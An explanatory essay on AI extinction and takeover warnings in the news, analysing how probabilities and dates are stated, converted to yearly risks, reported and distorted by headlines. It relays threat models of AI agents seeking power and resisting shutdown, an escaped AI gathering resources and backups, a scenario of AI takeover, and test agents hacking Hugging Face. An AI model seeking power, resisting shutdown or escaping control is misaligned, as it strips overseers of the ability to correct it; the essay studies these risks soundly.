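# AI extinction and takeover in the news: how the dates in the warnings affect public fear and support for precaution

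## What does a warning about AI catastrophe claim?

Since about 2014, scientists, company executives and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned in the news that AI could take control away from humans or kill all of them. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a joint statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war (AFP, in Geo News' *Doomsday tech*, 2026). Many of the warnings include a date. Some cover the next hundred years and others the next thirty, and by 2026 some of the most widely read concerned the end of the decade.

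An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the term more narrowly, for the case where "everyone's dead". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he distinguished this from a world in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". That world would still be an existential catastrophe under the broader definition. It would also be an AI takeover, which means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot take back, whether or not humans go extinct.

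Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The idea is decades older than the systems that now worry people. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

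### Why some researchers fear losing control

Reporters usually describe two ways AI could lead to disaster. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both. The argument about losing control is less obvious than the one about misuse, and it does not assume that the AI hates people.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explained why an AI might seek power in a July 2025 interview, transcribed as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). An AI agent, a system that acts in the world over many steps, needs to be able to set its own subgoals. Someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, for example, first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with nearly any goal. More power makes most tasks easier, and an agent that is switched off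 can't complete any. So an agent with a harmless assignment can have reason to gather power and resist being turned off, even if no engineer intended it.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI ordered to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would understand that the people who gave the order wanted a better world to live in. This reassures Hinton only a little, because he thinks that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have, and that a much smarter system would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

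Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an out-of-control AI could kill people by using robots to make and spread new pathogens, or by hacking early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. He added that the fear is not about current systems, and that for the next year or two he considers human misuse the higher risk.

Other experts reject the argument. Yann LeCun, who is about as eminent in the field as Hinton, holds that people build AI and so decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy replies that developers no longer design these systems in that sense, but set up a model, feed it data and computing power, and find out afterwards what it can do. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's estimate of the probability of catastrophe below 0.01% and Yampolskiy's at 99.999999%.

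### The five parts of a warning

A complete warning includes an event, a probability, a horizon (the period within which the event may happen), a condition and a speaker. Few warnings in the news include all five.

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. On 9 September 2026, he posted in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (TechSpot, 2026). He therefore gave the death of every human being a probability of more than 10% by about September 2036, and "personally" shows that this was his own estimate, not his employer's. He gave no condition under which the catastrophe would be avoided, though he did say that Anthropic has no plan yet for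 aligning superintelligence.

Other warnings are often vague about the event. Researchers call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom), but *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that "doom" covers several different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which leaves unclear whether anyone dies. In a 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he meant a 20% chance that AI kills everybody or a certainty that it kills 20% of people. Hinton meant the first. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but humanity would survive the loss of a fifth of its people.

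The probabilities are judgements. Hinton said of his own that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Axios reports that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. This seems right, and it means the 10% is unlike a failure rate for jet engines, which engineers get by counting failures. The number is still informative, because someone who says 10% is at least rejecting both 0.01% and 90%.

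Small differences of wording can move the horizon by years. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's about six years later. Amodei's 25%, as Axios reported it, has no horizon. The horizon also determines when anyone could check the claim, if anyone ever can.

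The conditions in a warning matter most to a reader who wants to know what to do. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that if humans build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". This warning has two conditions, and its outcome falls short of extinction. Yampolskiy's warning is also conditional. He sees no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and he advises against creating them.

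A conditional probability is not comparable with an unconditional one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within some period, and a 20% chance of extinction within that period if they do. If nothing else in AI could cause extinction, the unconditional risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The researcher could give a newspaper either figure without changing their view.

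Then there is the question of whose claim it is. Coxon's best-known sentence is a report of what other people believe. And two of the most quoted estimates owe something to the journalists who passed them on:

- In December 2024 NDTV reported that Hinton saw a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. His quoted reply, when BBC Radio 4 asked whether his view had changed, was "Not really, 10% to 20%." The thirty years are in the report and not in the quotation. The horizon in the July 2025 interview came from Thompson, who put to him a figure of about 20% in the next twenty years; Hinton answered "More or less, yes." In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).
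- Business Insider gave Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9% within the next hundred years, from his June 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. When Fridman asked for the probability, Yampolskiy asked for the timeframe, and it was Fridman who proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied with an argument and no number: controlling superintelligence would mean getting the most complex software ever made right at the first attempt and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Fridman's introduction had already put him at "99.99 and many more nines".

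So the 99.9% is a fair rendering of Yampolskiy's pessimism, and a poor basis for arguing about the third nine.

### Putting probability and horizon together

To compare warnings with different horizons, it helps to turn each one into a yearly hazard: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call the hazard h and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The probability p that the event happens at some point in those T years is whatever remains:

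p = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Solving for the hazard gives h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). For Hubinger's estimate, p is at least 0.1 and T is 10 years, so h is at least 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year.

| Estimate | Probability | Horizon | Yearly hazard | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, June 2024, as reported | 99.9% | 100 years | 6.7% | 50% |
| Hinton, December 2024, as reported | 10 to 20% | 30 years | 0.35 to 0.74% | 3.5 to 7% |
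| Hinton, July 2025 | about 20% | 20 years | 1.1% | 11% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | 10 years | more than 1% | more than 10% |

The most alarming estimate also has the most distant date. At a steady hazard, a 99.9% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years means even odds of catastrophe within ten, although "within a hundred years" sounds like a problem for people not yet born. Dividing 99.9 by 100 gives a misleading 1% a year. Division is roughly right for small probabilities but fails for large ones, because humanity can go extinct only once. Every year has to be very dangerous to leave just one chance in a thousand of lasting the century.

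Adding nines to a probability raises the implied yearly risk more than it appears to. Over the same hundred years, TechRadar's 99.999999% works out at about 17% a year and 84% within ten years. At the other end of the table, Hinton's 20% in twenty years and Hubinger's 10% in ten imply almost the same yearly risk. In an interview fourteen months earlier, Hinton had more or less accepted the figure that caused an uproar in September 2026.

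Readers cannot convert a speaker's probability of disaster into a yearly risk unless the speaker gives a time period. A 25% chance of disaster is 2.8% a year if the speaker means within a decade and 0.29% a year if they mean within a century.

A constant hazard is a simplification that probably none of these people believes. Hubinger said that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. His 10% could therefore mean almost no risk for five years and then about 2% a year for the next five. Yampolskiy told Fridman that if their only disagreement was about decades rather than years, "I can go with that". If the danger is zero for twenty years and steady for the remaining eighty, his implied chance of catastrophe within ten years falls from 50% to zero. Within thirty years it is still about 58%, far above the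 10 to 20% that the press reported for Hinton over the same period, so only the thirty-year comparison holds under both assumptions.

Extending the formula beyond the period the speaker named raises a deeper problem, because it assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. At Hubinger's minimum rate, the risk over a century would be 65%, but he never gave a figure for a century. The danger may be concentrated in the period when people first build something smarter than themselves and either keep control of it or lose it. If they keep control, the yearly risk might then become very small. LeCun's objection applies here too, since a constant risk suits lightning strikes better than something people choose to build. The yearly figure is useful mainly for comparing different warnings on one scale.

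### AI timelines, medians and modes

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given ability, but journalists and readers often mistake it for a forecast of when catastrophe will happen. In April 2025 Hinton told CBS, referring to superintelligent AI, that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". PPC Land reported the forecast under a headline about a superintelligence takeover within two decades. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive gives a date for takeover only if one also assumes that a takeover will follow within a given time.

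Yampolskiy distinguished between when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and when a catastrophe would follow, which Fridman asked about separately. He defined AGI as a system able to perform in any domain a human can, and said it was perhaps two years away, going by prediction markets and company heads. But a system able to escape human control might wait, perhaps for a decade, while it gathered resources and made backups. On this view, even someone who knew exactly when AGI would arrive could infer little about the year of the disaster.

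Timelines also come in two easily confused forms. A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. A modal forecast is the single most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give 12% to 2029, nothing to earlier years and less than 12% to each later year, with the cumulative total reaching 50% only in 2035. Her modal forecast is 2029 and her median forecast is 2035. A newspaper might report that she "expects it in 2029", even though she thinks there is an 88% chance that it won't happen that year.

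A forecast of AI catastrophe often has no median year. If someone puts the total chance of extinction from AI at 10 or 20%, the cumulative probability never reaches 50%, however long the horizon. The mode, or most likely year, always exists but can be close to meaningless. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year if it has not happened already. The most likely year is then always the next one, even though its chance is only 1%, because the event can happen in the second year only if it did not happen in the first.

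## Which dates have public figures given, and how have they moved?

The modern run of warnings in the news begins with the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He gave no date. The hundred years that people associate with him come from a London conference in May 2015, where he said that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years" and that people had to make sure the computers' goals matched their own. In January 2016, in remarks around his BBC Reith Lectures, he mentioned a century again, but as the least time humanity would need to settle in space. He said people would have to be very careful until then, and the dangers he listed were nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. Hawking did not give a date for extinction by AI in any of the three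 statements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has written about the danger of AI since the early 2000s, was already giving a near date in 2017. That January, he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. If the world still exists on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

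### 2023 to 2025

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the subject into ordinary news, at first mostly without dates. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop work on more powerful systems. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, recalls the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". The same month Yudkowsky wrote in *Time*, without giving a date, that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth.

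Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That week he wrote on Twitter that his new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20% at the time, but gives no period for them. Press reports in December 2024 gave the period as thirty years.

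At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence joint statement that listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives no date, probability or condition, which is presumably why hundreds of people with different views could all sign it. CNN complained at the time that most newsrooms had treated it as just another headline, and that some large ones had not put it on their homepages.

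A few weeks later, in June 2023, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute asked 119 chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity. Eight per cent said that it could in five years and 34% in ten, while 58% said that it never could. The survey gives no probabilities, so an executive who answered "ten years" might have thought the disaster nearly certain or merely possible. Headlines that month also attributed a two-year horizon to the British government adviser Matt Clifford.

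Yudkowsky did give a time frame when the *Guardian* pressed him in February 2024. He said he had a sense that "our current remaining timeline looks more like five years than 50 years", and added that it could be two or ten. Roman Yampolskiy gave his hundred-year figure four months later, in a conversation with Lex Fridman. By September 2025 Yampolskiy too was talking about 2030, according to Storyboard18's *AI could eliminate 99% of jobs by 2030, warns computer science professor* (2025), but he used that date mainly to forecast mass unemployment.

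By then, forecasts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) only about five years away. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was early 2030 (Growiec, 2025). In April, a Google DeepMind paper predicted that AI would match human skills by 2030 and warned of threats that could "permanently destroy" humanity. Fortune put both the date and the warning in the headline of its article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, ends with AI in control around 2030.

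In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their whole claim, which consists of an outcome and a condition. They refuse to name a year because some features of the future are easy to foresee and others are hard. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think the outcome of building superintelligence with present methods is similarly easy to predict, but the year is not. This position is at least consistent, and it avoids the risk of a missed deadline, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether to worry this year.

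### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. In his seven posts, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", the office messaging app.

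That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon thought such scares had made agreements on pace between American laboratories more realistic, but he doubted that anyone was on course to prevent a global race. He wrote that stopping one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

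The most widely repeated sentence came from the third post and was about what "the people building AI" believe could happen "by the end of the decade". None of the posts quoted in the press explains why the limit should be the decade. The phrase also doesn't specify a year. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) took it to mean 2030, adding "hopefully I'm wrong". Most headlines also used 2030, though on a strict reading the decade could end on the last day of 2029.

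Evan Hubinger replied the next day with an estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted him alongside Coxon and Hubinger. Nolan (2026) made clear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was writing in a personal capacity. Marks also said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

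The share of "the people building AI" who hold this belief is less clear than the thread implies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says many employees of the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, but he is not sure they are a majority. He himself considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The first had 169 million views by 13 September. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat "to shiny products", and drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million.

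It is tempting to credit the date, because Leike's and Sharma's best-known lines have none and Coxon's has a near one. But a good deal else had changed as well, and the people who tried to explain the difference mostly pointed to other things:

- The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks that the replies did it. A resignation is one person's claim, but this time people who still worked there confirmed it within hours.
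- Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, points to the Hugging Face attack, which had given readers a real case of AI doing what would be a crime if a person did it. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had since dried out.
- Lichtenberg points to anger over data centres, which had become majority opposition in American polls in February and March 2026. He adds a less flattering possibility, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep meeting it. A cascade can carry a true claim as easily as a false one, so the view count is no evidence either way about the danger.

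The cases differ in so many ways that nobody can infer the effect of the date from the view counts. Measuring it requires an experiment that changes only the date.

Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, gave the shortest horizon so far in an open letter to his family, published on Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as likening the chance "that humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" of the most advanced AI work. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits both the slowdown condition and the mention of disempowerment. Jurkovic also gave a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays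 at the end of 2027, either because an AI has taken over or because something has badly disrupted daily life. He called the numbers personal assessments, and he has previously acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers.

### Did the dates really come closer?

| Warning | Event | Horizon | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, May 2015 | Computers overtake humans | 100 years | 2115 |
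| Yudkowsky's bet, January 2017 | AI ends the world | 13 years | 2030 |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | None | – |
| Chief executives, June 2023 | AI could destroy humanity | 5 or 10 years | 2028 or 2033 |
| Yudkowsky, February 2024 | End of humanity | Nearer 5 years than 50 | About 2029 |
| Yampolskiy, June 2024, as reported | Extinction | 100 years | 2124 |
| Hinton, December 2024, as reported | Extinction | 30 years | 2054 |
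| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence | None | – |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | "End of the decade" | About 2030 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | 2036 |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Destruction or disempowerment | 4 years | 2030 |

The dates in the warnings have moved closer. None of the 2026 warnings extends beyond 2036, whereas timeframes of 30 and 100 years still appeared in 2024. The speakers changed too. Hawking was a physicist outside the AI industry, while Coxon and Hubinger worked at one of the companies competing to develop AI.

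A list like this is weaker evidence than it seems because its entries were selected. It contains warnings that became famous, and a near date probably helps a warning become famous. It includes almost no researchers who expect no catastrophe or who decline to name a year. The dates also come from different people, so the average would fall if the more pessimistic people began to speak up or reporters began to call them, even if nobody had changed their mind. The events differ too, since the first row is about computers overtaking humans and the last is about disempowerment.

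Someone who has expected 2030 all along would also seem more alarmed each year without having changed their opinion, because the date keeps getting closer. That year was thirteen years away when Yudkowsky made his bet and four years away when Jurkovic wrote to his family.

Following one person over time avoids some of these problems, and Hinton is the best case. His reported horizon was thirty years in December 2024 and twenty in July 2025. In November 2026 Faisal gave it as a 10% chance "within a decade", the period that Hubinger had used. The shorter horizons may not reflect a change in Hinton's own view, because he doesn't supply the period himself in any of the quotations, and Fortune (2026) was still printing the thirty-year version in August 2026. The reported probability also fell with the horizon, from 20% in twenty years in 2025 to 10% in ten in 2026, so the implied risk stayed at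 about 1% a year.

By contrast, Jurkovic's warning has a higher risk as well as a nearer date. A 50% chance over the four years and one month to the end of 2030 implies about 16% a year, more than twice the rate implied by Yampolskiy's 99.9% in a century. However, Jurkovic's estimate covers a wider range of outcomes and applies only if nobody slows down.

### What the researchers said when someone asked them all

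Asking a large group of researchers the same questions more than once avoids relying on a hand-picked list. AI Impacts, a research project in California, did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One question asked when machines, without help, would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date was almost the same in 2022, at 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

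Experts' timelines shortened sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but their view of the danger did not change. The typical respondent in 2022 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan reports. In 2023 the median was again 5%, now for the next hundred years, and the mean was 14.4%, according to the newsletter Impact AI. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents to the 2023 survey answered the question without the hundred-year limit, and their median was also 5%. Either the researchers think the whole danger lies within this century or, more likely, many of them pay little attention to the period when they answer.

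This suggests one way catastrophe dates could move closer without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Someone who has always given superintelligence a one in twenty chance of ending badly, and who now expects it to arrive thirteen years sooner, will give an earlier date for the same risk.

The surveys do not support the dates given in 2026, though. Nolan remarks that the 2022 survey's median answer of 10% to a question about losing control of AI is "close to the one Hubinger cited". But that question had no time limit, while Hubinger's answer covered ten years, so the two figures are not equivalent. If the typical researcher's 5% is spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum yearly rate. The forecast of 2047 is also eleven years after Hubinger's decade ends.

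There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these dates. The last survey round took place in late 2023, three years before AI agents hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so its dates are probably outdated. The answers also depend heavily on wording, which shows that the experts do not have a precise date in mind. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the 50% year was 2116, nearly seventy years later than when it asked about automating every task, although the two achievements are almost the same.

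### Are the warnings marketing?

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing to list at more than $1 trillion. These plans are why Coxon's thread includes the line "This is not a marketing stunt", and why many readers did not believe it.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the charge that the warnings are marketing, because he does not accuse anyone of lying. He argues that even a sincere warning can help sell AI. Companies that have raised so much money need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying it could end civilization makes it sound that powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*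 (2026). He argues that insiders who speak of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the fantasy distracts from the harm AI already does. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for self-criticism that works as advertising, and points out that companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the coverage. Other critics suspect that the warnings are meant to invite regulation that only the largest firms could afford.

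These critics could also point to the dates, though they don't. Investors won't wait a hundred years, so a warning about AI that far off wouldn't help a company sell shares. A warning that AI might overpower humanity by 2030 implies that it will be able to do almost anything by then, which is what a company about to go public would like people to think. The dates did move closer as the companies' listings approached, as one would expect if the warnings were marketing.

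Coxon answered by telling Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* says that he had been there four months and needed six; TechSpot dates his arrival to July 2026, which would mean he stayed about two. Either way, he left without the shares. Forlini thinks that this shields him from the criticism that he stands to make millions from Anthropic's listing. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, but someone who wanted those shares to rise would be unlikely to propose a ban on improving the product.

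The charge fits other speakers even less well. Hinton left his job at Google to talk about the risk. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy have no AI to sell and want nobody to build superintelligence. Hawking's first warning came a year before OpenAI existed. The researchers who moved their forecast forward by thirteen years were answering a questionnaire. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked" in private as well. Serazio's own research also slightly weakens his case. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so the companies evidently don't choose extinction as a theme when they pay to persuade the public.

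People who push back on the warnings can have motives too. *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang pleaded for a more rational and grounded discussion of the dangers. Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. A possible motive alone is not a good reason to dismiss his view, or Hubinger's.

The accusation of deliberate marketing is therefore weak. Serazio's milder claim, that the warnings help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends, may well be true, but it has little bearing on whether the warnings are right. A better reason for caution is the way insiders come to agree with one another. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects the commercial explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the companies could drop their riskiest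 agents with almost no loss of projected revenue, and he suspects a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. Lambert, who considers Coxon entirely genuine, describes the same "religious energy" in the laboratories and thinks it distorts the forecasts made there.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel alleges an organised campaign. He writes that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI risk, before he joined either company, though he calls Coxon's fear heartfelt. There was certainly some planning, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. As paddo says, that is an ordinary press embargo, and Lambert doubts that anyone involved foresaw the result.

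If Newport and Lambert are even partly right, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton are not four independent sources for the date. They worked at one company, with the same colleagues and the same assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. They have also seen unreleased systems that Newport and Lambert have not, which is the best reason to listen to them. Outsiders can't weigh that advantage, because none of the four published the evidence behind the date. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" for this reason, and Axios urged its readers to take the warnings seriously but conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise".

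## What do newsrooms do to a forecast?

Many people know these warnings only from headlines. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of AI news, attributes this partly to paywalls and news aggregators, which show the headline and hide the article. A headline has room for about a dozen words, too few to include the event, its probability, its date, any conditions and who made the forecast, so editors have to leave something out. They often keep the date but sometimes attach it to a different event or person.

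### Matt Clifford's two years

On 5 June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was helping the British prime minister Rishi Sunak set up an AI taskforce, gave an interview to the channel TalkTV. The fullest account is the Press Association's report in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Clifford talked about several dangers, and he did not give them all the same date:

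- People could already use AI to design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Such threats "could kill many humans – not all humans", given "where we would expect models to be in two years' time".
- Computers might surpass human intelligence in two years, but he conceded that this was at the "bullish end of the spectrum".
- When the interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered "I think it is not zero." He gave no period.

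The two years in his remark about deaths refer to when AI models would have certain abilities. Even if a model in June 2025 could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, somebody would still have to want to make it, get the materials and succeed, so the deaths might come that year, ten years later or never.

The Independent's headline *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* made the date ambiguous. It could mean that AI will be able to kill many people within two years, or that many people may be dead by then. Clifford, the adviser, meant something close to the first, but a reader who sees only the headline will probably take it the second way. The article's opening sentence clears this up by describing AI that might become "powerful enough" to kill many people. The qualifiers "not all humans", "bullish" and "not zero" appear further down.

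Much of that article matches the Irish Times report almost word for word, so both papers seem to have used the same agency copy. Yet the Irish Times attached the two years to "killer weapons", which is closer to what Clifford said. Both papers had the same quotations, so the difference came from the headline writers. The National (2023) did better in one respect, because its headline included a condition, "without regulation".

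Verdict, a business technology site, went furthest, warning that society "may have just two years to save the world", a deadline that appears in none of Clifford's reported quotations. It also reported that he saw a "zero" chance of AI wiping out humanity, when he had said "not zero". The article made him sound both more and less alarmed than he was, which looks more like haste than a plan to frighten people.

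The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views. He wrote on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". His complaint is fair, but he had said "kill many humans" and "two years" in one sentence on television, and most editors would have put that in a headline.

### AI 2027 and the delayed end of humanity

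In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It tells a month-by-month story of how AI might become superintelligent. In early 2027 AI systems learn to write software without human help. They then speed up research on their own successors, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030; in the other, they slow down and people stay in control. The year in the title is therefore when AI takes over programming and research, three years before extinction in the worse ending.

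Kokotajlo and his co-authors released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and the next month several newspapers reported that the date had slipped. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* explained in its first sentence that Kokotajlo now thought AI would take longer "to be able to code autonomously". Both headlines presented a revised forecast about programming as a delay in humanity's possible destruction.

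Other headlines were cruder. *Inc* ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the *Daily Mirror* ran "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The forecasters' position was that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". AI Futures Project replied to the press in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which identifies three kinds of mistake.

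The simplest change newsrooms made was to present a forecast as certain. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Mirror* implied that *AI 2027*'s authors had been sure an AI milestone would arrive in 2027, although *AI 2027* emphasised their uncertainty several times.

The next mistake was to compare an old mode, the most likely year, with a new median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event. In AI forecasts the median usually comes later, because the forecaster gives some probability to a breakthrough taking decades. A forecaster can therefore seem to have changed her mind when a reporter quotes the mode in one article and the median in the next.

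The new figure was also not quite a median, because the authors got it by setting every input in their model to its own median. The result can differ a good deal from the median of the model's results, and a reporter could hardly guess this from a number on a website. Suppose, for example, that AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, so the model with median inputs gives two years in total. But both breakthroughs come quickly only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64% of cases at least one of them takes ten years, so the true median is eleven years.

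The remaining mistake was attributing the forecast to the wrong person. The model's website opened with settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, and labelled them as his. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* all treated the result as Kokotajlo's. This matters because the two men's forecasts were about four years apart in January 2026.

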